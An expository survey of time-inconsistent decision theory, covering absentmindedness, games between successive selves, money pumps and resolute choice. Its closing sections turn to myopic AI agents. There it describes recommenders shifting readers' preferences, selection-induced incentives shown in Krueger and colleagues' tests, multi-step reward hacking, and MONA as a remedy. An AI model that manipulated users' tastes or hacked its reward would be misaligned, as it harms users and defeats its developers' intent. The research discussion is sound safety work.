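Using the same decision rule at several time steps can benefit an agent when others know about the rule. Wittbrodt studies a negotiation in which one party makes offers until a deadline and the other accepts or refuses them without being able to tell how many rounds remain. This can also describe a responder with no memory failure, such as a committee that knows the date but whose mandate fixes which offers to accept regardless of how many rounds are left.

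Suppose there are two rounds with no discounting and two possible deals. The proposer's favourite gives the proposer 2 and the responder 1, and the responder's favourite gives the proposer 1 and the responder 2. If they fail to agree, both get 0. A responder who recognised the last round would accept either deal in that round, so the proposer could insist on its favourite and get 2.

With a shared rule, another equilibrium exists. The responder accepts the proposer's favourite deal with probability 1/2 whenever it is offered. The proposer offers its favourite in the first round and each deal with probability 1/2 in the second. The responder's expected utility rises from 1 to 1.125, while the proposer's falls from 2 to 1.5. Their total expected utility falls because they fail to agree with probability 1/8.

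Wittbrodt assesses departures from the rule in the same way as Aumann, Hart and Perry, and proves that the responder behaves like someone who commits in advance to one rule for all rounds. In the example, a responder who commits to accepting with probability $p$ gets $1 + p/2 - p^2/2$ against this proposer. This payoff is highest at $p = 1/2$.

Games with absentminded players always have a causal equilibrium, but they may not have an evidential one. Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a penalty shoot-out that can lack one. The shooter picks a side twice using the same rule and can score only if the two choices agree. An agent without opponents always has both kinds of equilibrium, because it always has an optimal policy.

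### Drawing a shared rule

An ordinary influence diagram cannot show that two decisions share a rule. If the driver's diagram has two decision nodes, he appears free to choose a different rule at each exit. If it has only one, he appears to take the same action at both exits, although a random rule may lead to different actions.

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues solve this by separating the choice of a rule from its uses. A single decision node represents the rule, and arrows run from it to two chance nodes, one for the action at each exit. Another arrow runs from the first action to the second, because the driver reaches the second exit only by continuing at the first. The driver's options at the decision node are the possible values of $p$. This diagram suits the planning stage, but it cannot show the driver deciding to depart from the rule at one exit, because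 the actions are chance nodes.

In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) keep both exits as decision nodes and give them a common mechanism node. Each arrow from this node to a decision stands for a separate draw from the same rule. The diagram can represent a change that affects both exits, made at the mechanism node, or a change that affects only one exit, made at its decision node.

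Two decisions can share a mechanism node only if they have the same possible actions and the same possible information. An agent with perfect recall never meets this condition, because it always knows more at a later decision than at an earlier one.

Shared mechanism nodes also distinguish absentmindedness from other kinds of forgetting. Fox and colleagues describe two versions of matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, Bob submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day, but has forgotten what it was. He knows which of the two decisions he is making, so he has a separate rule for each. In the other, the coins start heads up and Bob decides whether to turn his over. If he sees heads, he cannot remember whether he has already decided, so he decides again using the same rule. The two versions have the same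 ordinary diagram and differ only in their mechanism nodes. In both, there may be no Nash equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each decision.

Fox and colleagues add a node for a random draw at the start, with arrows to all of the agent's decisions, so that the agent can use the draw to coordinate its actions. This helps the forgetful Bob make his two moves agree.

Modellers sometimes also merge mechanism nodes to summarise repeated learning. Suppose an algorithm repeatedly chooses between slot machines and observes what they pay. Its rule at step 2 depends on its choice and payoff at step 1, so the full diagram has arrows from those two nodes to the second rule. The modeller can leave out the first choice and payoff and draw a direct arrow from the first payoff's mechanism to the second rule. The modeller then merges the two rules into one node and the two payoff mechanisms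 into another, which leaves a small diagram in which the algorithm's rule depends on how the machines pay.

Observing the merged rule means observing the rule at step 2, while intervening on it means setting the rule at both steps. The algorithm does not have to use the same rule at both steps. It may choose between the machines at random at step 1 and then, at step 2, favour the one that paid, whereas the absentminded driver has to use the same probabilities at both exits.

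## Separate decision nodes with different utilities

Economists often model an agent whose step objectives conflict as several players, one for each step, each with its own utility.

### The game between successive selves

Self $k$ is the agent at step $k$. Each self controls one decision node and maximises its own step objective, $J_k$. The selves share one stream of rewards but weight it differently. In a multi-agent influence diagram, the rewards can be chance nodes, and each self can have a utility node that sums them using that self's weights. The weights are fixed in advance, so no self can change a later self's objective.

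Self $k$ cannot choose the later actions, so it has to predict them. A policy $\pi$ is a subgame perfect equilibrium of this game if, at every step $k$ and after every history $h$,

$$J_k(\pi \mid h) \ge J_k(\pi' \mid h) \quad \text{for every } \pi' \text{ that differs from } \pi \text{ only at step } k$$

The definition of time consistency used the same inequality but allowed $\pi'$ to be any policy. For an equilibrium, the inequality only has to hold when $\pi'$ differs from the equilibrium policy at a single step, which is the one-shot deviation test. If all the selves share one utility and there is a last step, a policy that passes this test is optimal. But if their utilities differ, a policy can pass the test even though every self would prefer a different one.

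Backward induction in which each self maximizes its own objective finds an equilibrium if there is a last step and each self has finitely many actions and knows what has happened so far.

### From Strotz to Peleg and Yaari

Strotz began his article with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his crew to tie him up and ignore him if he begs for release. Strotz called this strategy precommitment, which includes both removing later options and arranging a penalty for using them. Someone who can do neither can use consistent planning, which means rejecting every plan they would not follow and choosing the best of the rest. Someone who does not notice the conflict between their present and later preferences keeps making plans and dropping them.

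Robert Pollak corrected Strotz's derivation of the consistent plan in 1968. In *Variance strikes back*, Possamaï and Rossato (2025) credit Pollak, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari with turning Strotz's idea into a non-cooperative game between selves. Peleg and Yaari (1973) treat each decision period as a separate player and look for Nash equilibria.

Peleg and Yaari also noticed that the best consistent plan may not exist when choices vary continuously. Suppose self 1 has 10 to spend and wants to spend as much as possible, but above all wants self 2 to invest what is left. Self 2 invests if more than 4 remains, spends it if less than 4 remains, and is indifferent at exactly 4. If self 2 would spend the 4, self 1 has no best choice. Spending 5.99 is better than spending 5.9, and 5.999 is better still, but if self 1 spends 6, self 2 won't invest the rest.

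The problem disappears if self 2 settles the tie in self 1's favour. But with several earlier selves, a tie-break that suits one may not suit another. *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) shows that continuous choices cause trouble for the weighting used in the task example when there are more than three periods, if the person would always value some small commitment.

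### Solving the task example

Doing the task has a utility of −3 at step 1, −5 at step 2 or −8 at step 3. At every step, the person halves the utilities of all later steps. When they do the task depends on how they plan.

A committed person binds themselves at step 1 to the plan that looks best then, which is to do the task at step 2. This plan has a cost of 2.5 as judged at step 1.

A sophisticated person works backward. At step 2, doing the task would have a disutility of 5 and waiting would have a disutility of 4, so they would wait. Waiting at step 1 therefore means doing the task at step 3, which has a disutility of 4 as judged at step 1. Doing it at step 1 has a disutility of 3, so they do it then.

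At step 1, a naive person expects to do the task at step 2 for 2.5, so they wait. At step 2, they prefer to wait again, and at step 3 they do the task for 8.

| Planner | Does the task at | Actual cost | Cost with step 1's halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Step 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Sophisticated | Step 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Naive | Step 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Does not discount | Step 1 | 3 | 3 |

A person who does not discount picks the lowest of 3, 5 and 8. They behave the same way as the sophisticated person here, but would gain nothing from commitment.

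Commitment is worth $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ to the sophisticated person at step 1. The naive person places no value on it because they already expect to do the task at step 2, but commitment would save them $4 - 2.5 = 1.5$ by step 1's weights.

Gul and Pesendorfer use choices like these to infer what people expect to choose later. Suppose someone would rather have only option $x$ than a choice between $x$ and $y$, and values that choice no more than having only $y$. That person must expect to pick $y$.

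A penalty can replace a binding commitment. With an immediate fine of more than 1 for waiting at step 2, self 2 would lose more than 5 by waiting, and so does the task. A fine due at step 3 has to exceed 2, because self 2 gives it only half weight. Either way, the person never pays the fine, so self 1 loses nothing by arranging it.

Commitment helps self 1 but hurts self 2. It raises the actual cost from 3 to 5, and self 2 bears all of it, whereas under the sophisticated plan the task would already have been done before self 2's turn.

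### When foresight changes behaviour

The full version of the example adds a fourth Saturday, when the task has a cost of 13. Self 3 would now wait, because it counts that future cost as 6.5, which is less than the cost of 8 for doing the task immediately. Waiting at step 2 would therefore lead to the cost of 13, which self 2 also counts as 6.5, so self 2 does the task at a cost of 5. With this worse option added at the end, self 1 can leave the task to self 2 and get its favourite plan without the commitment it needed when there were only three Saturdays.

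Foresight can also leave a person worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a person with a coupon for one film, to be used on one of four Saturdays, when the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With the same halving, a naive person plans to wait for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday and gets 8. A sophisticated person foresees giving in on the third Saturday, so waiting on the second is worth only 4, less than the 5 available immediately. The person would therefore use the coupon on the second Saturday, which makes waiting on the first worth only 2.5. This is less than the 3 available immediately, so the person uses the coupon on the first Saturday.

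In other problems, foresight makes no difference. Suppose a person consumes a stock of 12 over three steps. The utility of each amount is its logarithm, and the person halves later utilities as before. At step 1, the best plan is to consume 6, 3 and 3. At step 2, the person has 6 left and now prefers to consume 4 and then 2. A naive person therefore consumes 6, 4 and 2, as does a person who foresees the change.

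A sophisticated person knows that self 2 will consume two-thirds of whatever is left. With logarithmic utility, this split lowers self 1's utility by the same amount however much is left, so self 1 still consumes 6 and the result is again 6, 4 and 2. A time-consistent person with fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would choose the same amounts. Pollak found that naive and sophisticated plans coincide under logarithmic utility. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give two conditions under which the plans agree and a utility function with unchanging tastes can represent them.

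The task example cannot be redescribed this way. With all three dates available, the sophisticated person does the task at step 1. Without the option of step 3, they do it at step 2. A single fixed ranking of dates cannot produce both choices, since it would have to put step 1 above step 2 in one case and below it in the other. Lattimore and Hutter combine two such problems in one environment, where chance determines which one the agent faces, to prove that an equilibrium policy need not be optimal for any single set of weights.

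### What replaces the Bellman equation

For a single agent with exponential discounting, backward induction uses the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \Big)$$

where $V(s)$ is the best value attainable from state $s$. The function $V$ does two jobs here. It is what the next self maximises, and, multiplied by $\gamma$, it is also what the next self's behaviour is worth to the present self. This works only if one factor converts every valuation of the next self into the present self's valuation.

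The task example has no such factor, because its steps weight the remaining costs differently. Halving self 2's best value of −4 would give waiting at step 1 a value of −2, making it seem better than acting immediately, which has a value of −3. But waiting is actually worth −4 to self 1.

The remedy is to give each self its own record of what the later rules are worth to it. With the weights $d^k_t$, the value to self $k$ of what happens from a later step $t$ onward is

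$$V^k_t(s) = d^k_t\, r(s, \pi_t(s)) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^k_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

This equation does not include a maximum over actions, because self $k$ does not choose the action at step $t$. Self $k$ chooses only the action at step $k$, and it picks the $a$ that maximises $d^k_k\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^k_{k+1}(s')]$.

Gan and colleagues illustrate a recursion of this kind with a problem that can be told as a story about a worker at place A. Staying at A pays 4. Moving to B pays 0, but returning from B to A pays 10. Moving to C pays 4, and the worker then stays at C for 3 per step. The first self has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. The later selves go back and forth between A and B. The first self's options are then worth:

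- Staying at A: 4.10, because the next self will leave for B.
- Moving to B: 1.01.
- Moving to C: 4.33.

In equilibrium, the first self moves to C, which is not optimal under either discount factor alone. An agent with a factor of 0.1 throughout would stay at A, for a utility of 4.44, and one with a factor of 0.8 throughout would go to B.

When conflicts between selves come from the state instead of the date, the model has to track even more quantities. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, study agents whose criterion depends on a reference point that each self resets to the current state, as when investors measure success against their present wealth. The next self's criterion is therefore random, so the present self needs a separate continuation value for every possible reference point. With an objective such as mean minus variance, the agent must also track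 the expected payoff under the later selves' decision rules.

### Existence and number of equilibria

Backward induction starts at the last step, so it can't be applied directly to a problem without one. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists when actions and observations are finite and the distant future matters little enough. They set all rewards after step $N$ to zero, solve the shortened problem backward, and let $N$ grow. Some sequence of these solutions converges to a policy that is an equilibrium of the full problem.

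Their sliding-horizon example shows why the proof needs to pick out a sequence. In it, the reward for stopping rises at each step, and the agent counts only the present step and the next. If the last chance to stop is at step 10, self 10 stops, so self 9 waits for it. Self 8 expects self 9 to wait and doesn't count step 10, so it stops. The pattern continues back to step 1, with every even-numbered self stopping. If the last chance is at step 9, the odd-numbered selves stop instead.

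Both patterns are equilibria of the endless problem. One gives a reward of 2/3 at step 2, and the other gives 1/2 at step 1. The naive agent never collects a reward. Lattimore and Hutter think self 1 would do best to choose the better equilibrium, since it moves first. But they see the lack of a general rule for choosing between equilibria as a reason to use time-consistent weights.

These equilibria depend on the date. A program without a clock has to use the same rule at every step, and it may then have no deterministic equilibrium. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) includes a test problem like that of a person deciding when to have an aching tooth out. Each week of pain lowers utility by 2, and having the tooth out lowers it by a further 4 that week and ends the pain. A loss $k$ weeks away has weight $\tfrac12(0.99)^k + \tfrac12(0.01)^k$, which is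 1 this week, 0.5 next week and then falls very slowly.

Suppose the person can only go to the dentist or wait. If every later self would go immediately, waiting has a disutility of $0.5 \times 6 = 3$, less than the 4 from going now, so the person waits. If no later self would ever go, waiting has a disutility of about 99, so the person goes. So neither "always go" nor "never go" is an equilibrium.

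With a calendar, the person can go every third week. The loss from waiting is 3 if the next visit is one week away, 3.94 if it is two weeks away and 4.89 if it is three, so only a self who would otherwise wait three weeks would go. There are three of these equilibria, one for each week in which the first visit can fall. Without a calendar, the person can go with a probability of about 0.485 each week. The loss from waiting is then exactly 4, which makes the person indifferent between going and waiting.

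*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with finitely many states and very general discounting, there is an equilibrium in which the agent follows a randomised rule that doesn't depend on the date. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues point out that only time inconsistency makes randomising necessary in such problems, since with exponential discounting an agent that sees the state can do as well with a deterministic rule. They also criticise several reinforcement learning methods for non-exponential discounting because these compute a plan that is best for the first self but that later selves would abandon.

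Their proof adds a bonus to each step's reward, equal to a number $\lambda$ times the entropy of the agent's choice, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. With the bonus, each self has a single best response, in which the probability of an action grows with $e^{\text{value}/\lambda}$. This response changes smoothly with what later selves do, so a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees an equilibrium. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem. Cao and Wang extend the result to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards.

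In continuous time, researchers disagree about what counts as an equilibrium. A self that acts only for an instant has almost no effect, so the usual definition uses the rate of gain from a departure as the length of that departure shrinks to zero. Possamaï and Rossato note that an agent may still gain by leaving such a "weak" equilibrium, because the rate of gain can be zero at a point that is not a maximum. A "strong" equilibrium excludes these gains but does not always exist.

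### Computing an equilibrium

Gan and colleagues adapt backward induction to problems with no final step in which the discount factor approaches a limit over time. A small change in the discount factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, except at a finite number of critical values. If the limit is not one of these values, all selves after some step $T$ can use the same policy, and the algorithm works backward from $T$.

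The calculation is easy if $T$ is small, but $T$ may be enormous. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. This holds even if the discount factor is constant up to step $T$ and zero afterwards. The result depends on measuring an algorithm's running time against the length of the problem's description, since a date such as step 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write. Gan and colleagues also give an algorithm for approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by deviating. This algorithm allows the discount factor to approach a critical value.

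Another approach, policy iteration, starts with some policy for the later selves, finds each self's best response, treats these responses as the new policy and repeats. For a time-consistent agent, every round leaves the policy at least as good as before. This guarantee fails when the selves' objectives conflict, because a self that responds to the old policy may make things worse for earlier selves.

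Policy iteration still works in a problem with a last step and no ties. The last self's rule is final after one round, the second-to-last self's rule after two, and so on. The toothache problem has no last step, so the rule keeps alternating between going to the dentist and waiting. If the person expects their later selves to go, they wait, and if they expect their later selves to wait, they go.

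Cao and Wang prove that this cycle persists with a small entropy bonus of $\lambda = 0.01$. The computed value of the future jumps between about −51 and −3 forever. But they show that if discounting is strong enough, policy iteration approaches a unique equilibrium of the problem with the bonus, and its error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. A smaller bonus distorts the original problem less, but their guarantee of convergence then requires stronger discounting.

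Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, prove similarly fast convergence in continuous time with a fixed end date. Their result covers several sources of inconsistency, including rewards that depend on the starting state and objectives that are nonlinear in an expected value. It requires that the agent can control the average movement of the state but not the size of its random fluctuations. Because each round is not guaranteed to improve on the last, they instead show that the results of successive rounds get closer to each other, which also proves that an equilibrium exists.

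These methods assume a known environment. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) presents a method that instead learns from experience by alternating between two steps. The first step holds fixed a set of functions that describe how the future looks to different selves. This leaves an ordinary time-consistent problem, in which the method improves the policy by following the gradient of its value. The second step updates the functions to match the new policy.

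The method was tested on an investor who maximises mean minus variance and on one who tracks a target and discounts non-exponentially. In both tests the learned policies came close to the known equilibria. In the tracking problem, however, the learned policies varied more between training runs than policies learned under exponential discounting.

### The money-pump argument

Some philosophers and economists argue that conflicting step objectives are irrational in themselves, because a trader could exploit them. Suppose the person has booked the task for step 3. At step 1, a trader offers to move it to step 2 for an immediate fee of 0.5. At step 2, the trader offers to move it back for another 0.5. If the person treats each offer as final, they accept both, because the first seems to lower their cost from 4 to 3 and the second from 5 to 4.5. The task is then due at step 3 again, and they have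 paid 1 in fees.

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. At step 1 the person would pay to move the task from step 3 to step 2, and at step 2 they would pay to move it back.
2. A person accepts any trade whose immediate result they prefer at the time.
3. The trader knows nothing that the person does not know.
4. From 1 to 3, the person predictably ends up where they started, minus the fees.
5. Rational preferences do not lead to a predictable loss of this kind.
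6. The preferences in premise 1 are therefore irrational.

A sophisticated person violates premise 2. At step 1 they foresee that they would accept the second offer, so the first trade would cost them $0.5 + 0.25 + 4 = 4.75$ instead of 4, and they refuse it. They have the same preferences as the naive person but lose nothing, so this version of the argument counts against naive planning but not against the preferences. Strotz similarly saw "nothing patently irrational" in a conflict between one's present and future wishes, as long as the person takes it into account.

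Foresight does not stop every money pump. Suppose utility is proportional to money, and a lender offers a loan of 1 at each of steps 1, 2 and 3, with 1.5 due one step later. Each self counts the repayment as 0.75, so accepting gains it 0.25 whatever the other selves do. A sophisticated person therefore takes all three loans. Together, the loans are worth −0.25 to self 1, −1.5 to self 2 and −1.25 to self 3, while refusing them all would have given each self 0.

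Losing money to a lender does not by itself show that a person is time-inconsistent, because a time-consistent person with a discount factor of 1/2 would take the same loans. At step 1, though, the time-consistent person would value the sequence at about 0.44 and be content with it. The inconsistent person's choices leave every borrowing self worse off by its own standards, which cannot happen to a time-consistent person who follows an optimal plan.

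This second pump is a better argument against the preferences, since it doesn't assume that the person fails to think ahead. But premise 5 becomes harder to defend. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and many theorists consider neither irrational. Whether the same excuse applies to one person depends on how far their successive selves resemble different people.

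Gul and Pesendorfer question whether the behaviour in premise 1 reveals conflicting preferences, because a single constant ranking would also fit the same choices. Their example is a consumer who locks money away because they would otherwise spend it. Strotz explains this as a conflict between an earlier self who prefers saving and a later self who prefers spending. Gul and Pesendorfer instead give the consumer one ranking throughout, in which locked savings are best, spending available money is second, and resisting the temptation to spend it is worst. Under this ranking, the consumer is better off at every date if the money is locked away.

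### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen proposed another response in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person adopts the best plan at the start and later follows it because they adopted it, without any outside constraint. In the task example, they wait at step 1 and do the task at step 2. This gives self 1 a cost of 2.5 without paying up to 0.5 for a commitment. They also escape both pumps, since they can move the task to step 2 and leave it there, and can refuse all three loans.

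McClennen defends resolution on practical grounds. If resolute people do better than sophisticated ones by the standards they hold when they plan, it seems odd to call resolution irrational. He rejects separability, the assumption that a person should choose at each step as they would if the problem had begun there. Backward induction depends on this assumption, because anyone using it works out what self 2 will do without considering what self 1 decided.

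Strotz had already stated the main objection, that it is not rational to obey an old plan merely because it was once the best one. Self 1 wanted the task done at step 2 because that would save self 1 some cost. By step 2 that saving is in the past, and self 2 faces a cost of 5 for acting and 4 for waiting.

A defender of resolute choice could reply that people who make a resolution also come to care about keeping it. If breaking the resolution lowers self 2's utility by more than 1, self 2 does the task. But then self 2's utility has changed, so the resolution works like the fine described earlier, and an ordinary sophisticated planner would predict the same behaviour. Resolute choice is a distinct theory only if the person follows the plan even though waiting is still better by their present standards, and the objection is that doing so is irrational.

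A resolution may also fail. Suppose self 1 expects it to hold with probability $q$. If it fails, the person does the task at step 3, as a naive planner would. Waiting at step 1 then has an expected disutility of $2.5q + 4(1-q)$, which is below 3 only if $q$ is above 2/3, so someone less confident than that should do the task at step 1.

Resolute choice also gives self 1 the authority to decide for all the selves. This seems acceptable in the loan example, since each borrowing self does better if they all refuse than if they all accept. In the task example, however, self 2 loses 5 units of utility so that self 1 can be 0.5 better off. Self 2 could just as easily resolve at step 2 to do the task at step 3, so the theory needs to explain why the earlier resolution should take priority.

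## Agents that optimise only the current step's reward

The person in the task example gives later losses half weight. An agent that gives them no weight chooses each action for its immediate reward. At step 1, doing the task has a utility of −3 and waiting has 0, so the agent waits. At step 2 it compares −5 with 0 and waits again. At step 3 it has to do the task, which now has a utility of −8.

The naive person also loses 8, but only because they wrongly expect to do the task at step 2. The immediate-reward agent would still wait even if it predicted its own delays perfectly, because at step 1 it ignores any loss at step 3. A fine due at a later step has no effect on it, however large. An immediate fine for waiting at step 2 makes it do the task then only if the fine exceeds 5.

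Some AI researchers want agents that optimise only the current step's reward, because such agents have no reason to manipulate anything to obtain later rewards. For example, a program that recommends news can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like or by making their tastes more predictable. Changing readers' tastes increases reward only at later steps, so a program that optimises only the current reward gains nothing from it.

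### Two updates to the same parameters

Many learning programs use one set of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, to choose their actions at every step. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Reinforcement learning gradually changes $\theta$ to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The designer must decide which rewards to credit to each action.

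One option is to raise the expected total reward, $V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_u r_u]$. A complete run $\tau$ has probability $P_\theta(\tau)$, the product of the environment's probabilities and the agent's. Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta \nabla \log P_\theta$, the slope of $V$ is

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) \sum_u r_u\Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so only the agent's terms remain:

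$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_u r_u\Big]$$

Rewards from before step $t$ drop out of the term for $a_t$. They are already fixed when the agent acts, and the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the possible actions is zero, because the action probabilities always sum to 1. This gives the full update, which credits each action with its own step's reward and all later ones:

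$$g_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{u \ge t} r_u\Big]$$

The immediate update credits each action with its own step's reward only:

$$g_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, r_t\Big]$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$g_{\text{full}} - g_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{u > t} r_u\Big]$$

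This difference accounts for all the reward that an action gains or loses by changing later steps. Without it, training treats the states that the agent encounters as given. If actions cannot affect later rewards, the difference is zero and the two updates are the same.

In the task example, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of doing the task at steps 1 and 2 if it is still undone. The immediate update for $p_1$ has a slope of −3, so training lowers $p_1$ towards zero. The full update also includes the reward lost later if the agent waits, so its slope is $-3 + 5p_2 + 8(1-p_2)$. When $p_2 = 1/2$, the slope is 3.5, so training raises $p_1$.

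When steps share parameters, an update based on one step's reward also changes the agent's behaviour at other steps. The update can therefore affect later rewards, but no action gets credit for that effect.

### A prisoner's dilemma between successive steps

Developers often train several policies and keep the ones that score best. A policy's score includes rewards from situations that its own earlier actions created, so this selection can favour a policy for its influence on later steps, even if each parameter update uses only the current step's reward.

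Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test for this effect. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present action and its previous one, which it doesn't observe:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

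Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma between the agent's successive selves. Each self gets more reward by defecting, but an agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A learner passes the test if it defects, as an agent that counts only immediate rewards should.

If the agent cooperates with probability $p$ at every step, its average reward after the first step is $p - p/2 - 1/2 = (p-1)/2$, which has a slope of 1/2 in $p$. The immediate update has a slope of −1/2 at each step because it leaves out the 1 that cooperation adds to the next reward. Each update therefore pushes the agent towards defecting, even though always cooperating gives the highest average reward.

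Krueger and colleagues began with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that estimates updates like those above from sampled runs. With a discount factor of 0, which gives the immediate update, it almost never learned to cooperate.

They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best-scoring 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A learner's score was its reward on the last of the $T$ steps. Many of these populations failed the test, even though the learners still used the immediate update. Populations failed more often when $T$ was small, because selection then had more chances to act, and when they were large, because a large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner to copy.

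Selection restored cooperation even when the score was a single reward ($T = 1$). That reward depends on the previous action, which the same policy probably chose. In a population of cooperators, a learner that switches to defecting scores 1/2 once and −1/2 from then on, while the others keep scoring 0.

To separate this correlation from the effect of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues tried two more learners. One used a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the last $T$ steps. This learner cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1.

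The other was Q-learning, which here kept an average of the rewards received for each action and usually took the action with the higher average. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating would average −1/2. But an agent that tends to repeat its previous action mostly gets −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. In the other runs, it learned to defect, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

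The Q-learning failures occurred only with a contrived start, in which the agent had an artificial memory of getting −1/2 for defecting and began as if it had just cooperated. Without this start it always learned to defect, so the result shows that correlation can produce cooperation, but not that it often does.

A second test used prediction instead of rewards. A learner guessed two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both was 0. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them raised the present expected squared error by at least 0.25, but made the next prediction easier by removing all the variation in the other number at the next step. Under ordinary training the learner settled on guesses near zero, while under population-based training it often learned to sacrifice present accuracy.

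### A simulated news service and a proposed remedy

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A neural network learned to predict what each reader would click on. Seeing an article on a topic made readers more interested in that topic, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The service was therefore certain to change its audience, and the researchers tested whether selection would increase that change.

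Population-based training, with 20 learners selected for accuracy every 10 steps, produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training. It also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster, and it changed the interests more overall. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, selection was associated with less change than ordinary training.

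The proposed remedy, context swapping, gives each learner its own copy of the environment and rotates the learners through the copies at every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating still lowers a learner's reward by 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the learner that arrives next, which may be a rival in the selection. The method needs more copies than there are steps between selections, so that selection happens before any learner returns to an environment it has improved.

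Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most versions of the test, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time. With only 10 learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some cases. In the news simulation, the method had no clear effect on how much the audience changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the audiences drift apart and a learner has to behave differently in each copy.

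They also warn that removing a reason to change people's preferences doesn't create a reason to preserve them, so a recommender that gains nothing from changing its readers' preferences may still change them by accident. They often prefer such an agent to one that actively prevents change, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

### Systems that look beyond the present step

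It may be hard to tell in practice whether a system was trained with a short horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of a video service that picks each recommendation to maximise the predicted length of the whole session. Session length depends on what the user and the system do after each recommendation, even though the system seems to optimise one choice at a time. When developers regularly retrain such a system, its effective horizon may be the longest horizon among the metrics it optimises.

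How a system was trained is also different from what it tries to achieve. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the current training episode and −10 in the next. An agent that values only the present episode presses it every time, for a net −9 per press. Training on one episode at a time might produce such an agent but, according to the post, doesn't guarantee one.

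An agent can also think about the future without valuing it. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a language model that predicts the next move in a chess game probably has to work out how the opponent will reply several moves later. It can do this purely to make its current prediction accurate.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests that a system that values only the present prediction could still act for later ones if it adopted functional decision theory. This theory encourages an agent to cooperate with others that reason as it does, which could include its own future copies. Such a system might make a worse prediction now to make later examples easier, as in Krueger and colleagues' second test. This is a conjecture about how a capable system might reason. The Q-learning agents cooperated without such reasoning, because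 their averages reflected a correlation between successive actions.

### Adding an overseer's foresight

An agent that counts only immediate rewards is little use for tasks whose benefits come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer do the looking ahead. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

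$$r(s,a) + f(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the environment's immediate reward and $f$ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, describes the approval as a person's sense of whether an action is generally good. Training chatbots on people's ratings of single replies works in much the same way.

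MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent prepares at one step to collect a reward later in a way its developers didn't intend. In an influence diagram, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to one of that decision's utility nodes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every action has such paths to all later rewards. Under MONA, an action's utility nodes are that step's reward and approval, so no path to them passes through a later state.

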